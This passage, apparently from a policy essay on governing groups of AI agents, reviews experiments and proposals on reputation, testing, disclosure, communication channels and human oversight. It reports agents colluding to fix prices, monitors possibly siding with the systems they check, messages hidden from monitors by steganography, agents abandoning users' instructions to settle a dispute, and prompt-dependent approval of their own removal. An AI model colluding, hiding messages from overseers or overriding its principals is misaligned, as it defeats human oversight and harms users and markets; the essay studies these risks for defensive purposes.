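One proposal is to give agents a reputation through digital certificates. A marketplace could sign a record of a seller's completed deals, which the seller's agent would store and show to future buyers. Buyers could check the signature and decide whether they trust the marketplace. Some evidence suggests that records help, since cooperation among Claude agents grew less when Vallinder and Hughes shortened the history that donors could see.

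A bad record is a weaker deterrent to cheating when an operator can discard the agent and start another. Suppose cheating on one deal gains 50 credits, while a good record is worth 5 extra credits on each of the next 40 deals. If the agent can never regain its good record, cheating loses it 200 credits in later deals and doesn't pay. But if the operator can start a new agent for 10 credits and rebuild the record in five deals, the loss is only 35 credits and cheating pays.

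A certificate would therefore have to be tied to the owner as well as the agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators could withdraw certificates from offenders, and that the law might ban transactions with unregistered agents. Such rules would make it harder for small developers and anonymous users to take part.

### Bargaining with AI systems, or keeping people in charge

In these markets, agents represent people. A more radical approach would let AI systems bargain with people on their own behalf, so that both sides had something to lose from conflict. Chakraborty's "conditional mutualism" suggests a similar approach. Hammond and colleagues warn that people and AI systems could miss out on mutual gains if neither can make credible commitments or trust the other.

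The bargaining experiments can't show whether this would work, because the agents' goals came from their prompts and the gains went to someone else, if to anyone. An AI system would need reasonably stable interests to make a lasting bargain. In Rehm's experiment, changing one sentence in the prompt changed whether agents approved their own removal. Others could place little reliance on a promise from such an agent unless they also controlled its prompt.

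The opposite approach treats agreement among agents as a danger in itself. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents may fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal, fail to cooperate because their goals differ, or collude by cooperating where people need them to compete or check each other. If agents became better at reaching agreements, that would help with the first two failures but could make collusion worse. It could also undermine safety methods in which one AI system monitors another, since the monitor might side with the system it is meant to check.

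Hammond and colleagues agree that the safety of a single advanced system is far from solved, but they don't conclude that developers should first make each model reliable and keep people in authority, and worry about societies of agents later. They argue that even if every agent serves its own user faithfully, agents will come into conflict when their users' interests differ. In the programming dispute, each of the three agents had started by doing exactly what its instructions required.

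This objection weakens the case for putting individual alignment first more than it weakens the sceptic's case for human authority. Aligning each agent with its user doesn't determine which of three users should get their way. A person with authority over all three can decide, but only if the conflict reaches that person before the agents have settled it themselves.

### Testing groups of different sizes

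Baronchelli and his co-authors recommend testing AI systems in groups and, since their 2026 study, in groups of several sizes. Quadir notes that developers mostly test one agent at a time, and that group tests usually use a single size. The supporting evidence comes from the naming game, where one reversal of the agents' preferences appeared only in groups of six or more. Repeatedly doubling the group size from two agents to 16,384 would take 14 tests and place the reversal between four and eight agents.

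Testing large groups takes many calls to the model. If a group takes 15 rounds to settle, one run needs 720 calls with 24 agents and 300,000 with 10,000 agents. Detecting rare outcomes also takes many runs. If something harmful happens in one run in 100, a developer who does 50 runs will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

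Flint and colleagues' table of records avoids most of this cost, but only when agents have few options and a short memory. Flint also sees no reason to assume that collusion and deception are unaffected by group size. That is a good reason to test for both in groups of several sizes, but the naming-game results don't show whether size affects either. Anthropic ran its pricing game with three to eight sellers but doesn't report how the number of sellers affected their prices.

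### Mixing models

Using models from different developers could prevent every agent from making the same mistake. Copies of one model can be very alike, as the identical branch names show. In the experiment on pairs, different models found different errors, but the stronger model gave up correct judgements when the prompt asked for consensus.

A mixed group may also be less safe than a group made up only of its safest models. Emergence AI's mixed town had many crimes and its Claude town had none, though each figure comes from a single run. Nobody knows whether mixing models would weaken the collective biases in the naming game, strengthen them or prevent the group from agreeing. In 2025, Flint Ashery and colleagues left mixed populations to future work, and Quadir still lists them as a next step.

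Testing groups that mix different models is harder than testing copies of one model. A group of 24 agents can draw on four models in 2,925 proportions, so developers could try only a small sample. They would also need access to each other's models. The SIPRI essay points out that no existing framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents interact, and suggests neutral test environments that an international body could help to coordinate. Companies might be reluctant to submit unreleased models, and tests run after release would come too late to affect the launch.

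### Limiting the share of agents

Chen and colleagues recommend that designers choose the share of AI agents in a group to suit the group's purpose. They suggest a small share where people should keep setting the shared norms, as in public deliberation or creative teams. For brainstorming they suggest a medium share, which might stop a group from agreeing too early, and they urge caution about large shares.

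The researchers' recommendation of a small share is based on one group, in which three agents adapted to 21 people. Their advice about brainstorming has even less support. Groups with a medium share agreed less, but the researchers didn't test whether those groups had better ideas, and the drop in agreement disappeared when the agents used a smaller model.

Agents' share of posts may also be a better measure than their share of accounts, because people respond to what they read. If agents hold 10 per cent of the accounts on a platform and each posts 20 times as often as a person, they write 69 per cent of the posts. A platform would therefore have to limit how much agents post as well as how many there are.

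It would also have to know which accounts belong to people. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", a certificate that an account corresponds to one unique human. Some systems have other verified people vouch for a user, and others scan the user's iris. Both require people to reveal something about themselves, and neither prevents someone with a verified account from letting an agent write the posts. The main drawback of a strict limit would be losing any useful work the excluded agents could have done.

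### Telling people who is an agent

Chen and colleagues favour disclosing that an agent is an AI, but they didn't test this. Other experiments suggest that disclosure can have drawbacks. Players with an AI label earned less in the group bargaining game, and bots in the repeated prisoner's dilemma lost their advantage once people knew they were playing with bots.

Baronchelli raises a similar concern about scientific journals, where a norm of declaring that ChatGPT edited a text could disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers.

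A platform could instead tell people what share of a group's members are agents, without labelling individuals. People might then be more careful about adopting the group's habits, and they couldn't single anyone out for a worse deal. The public goods game gives this idea some indirect support, since the AI label made no measurable difference when players saw only the group's total. But knowing only the share would not help someone who wanted to avoid copying agents. An experiment would have to compare the two kinds of disclosure directly.

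### Opening and closing channels

Whether agents should be able to write to each other depends on whom they work for. Agents that share a task may need to divide it up and exchange what they find, but agents working for different sellers can use messages to fix prices.

Anthropic tested the benefits of working together by asking 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.

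However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents. Within the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of communicating from the benefit of choosing where to look. Twelve flaws turned up in both searches, and the independent agents found only nine that the group had missed.

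Closing channels between competitors also has limited value, since the sellers in Anthropic's experiment still matched one another's prices without a private channel. A channel that the platform can read might be better than none, because agents that fixed prices there would leave written evidence. The pricing experiments didn't test monitored channels and only compared private channels with none. With a monitored channel, the platform would have to protect confidential business information, and it could miss messages hidden in ordinary text, a technique called steganography that Hammond and colleagues include among the risks of collusion.

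### Referring conflicts to people

The contest between programming languages is the best argument for referring conflicts to a person, because the agents settled peacefully by abandoning two users' instructions. Mythos 5 agents often asked for a person to step in. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found no agent that had tried to alert anyone, so an operator can't count on agents to report problems.

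Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would watch every transaction and flag suspicious ones, automated judges would freeze those and collect evidence, and human experts would decide the most difficult or serious cases. All of this would depend on records that the agents couldn't alter.

People couldn't review everything that the monitors flagged. Suppose agents conduct a million negotiations a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 10,890 cases, of which only 900 are harmful. At ten minutes per case, reviewing them would take about 227 people a full eight-hour day. The automated judges would have to remove most of the false alarms without removing the harmful cases. If the judges ran on the same model as the agents, they might make the same mistakes,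 so mixing models could be especially useful here.

Referral also takes time, and agents need to know what to do while they wait. In the programming dispute, the agents could have restored the original software and left it running. A trading agent has no neutral option like this, because holding an asset while its price falls is also a decision. For trading, designers would have to set limits in advance instead of relying on a person to intervene.

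Finally, the person needs authority over both sides. If the three programming agents worked for one company, a manager could choose a language in a few minutes. Two companies whose agents clash have no common manager, so they would need to agree beforehand on who will decide.
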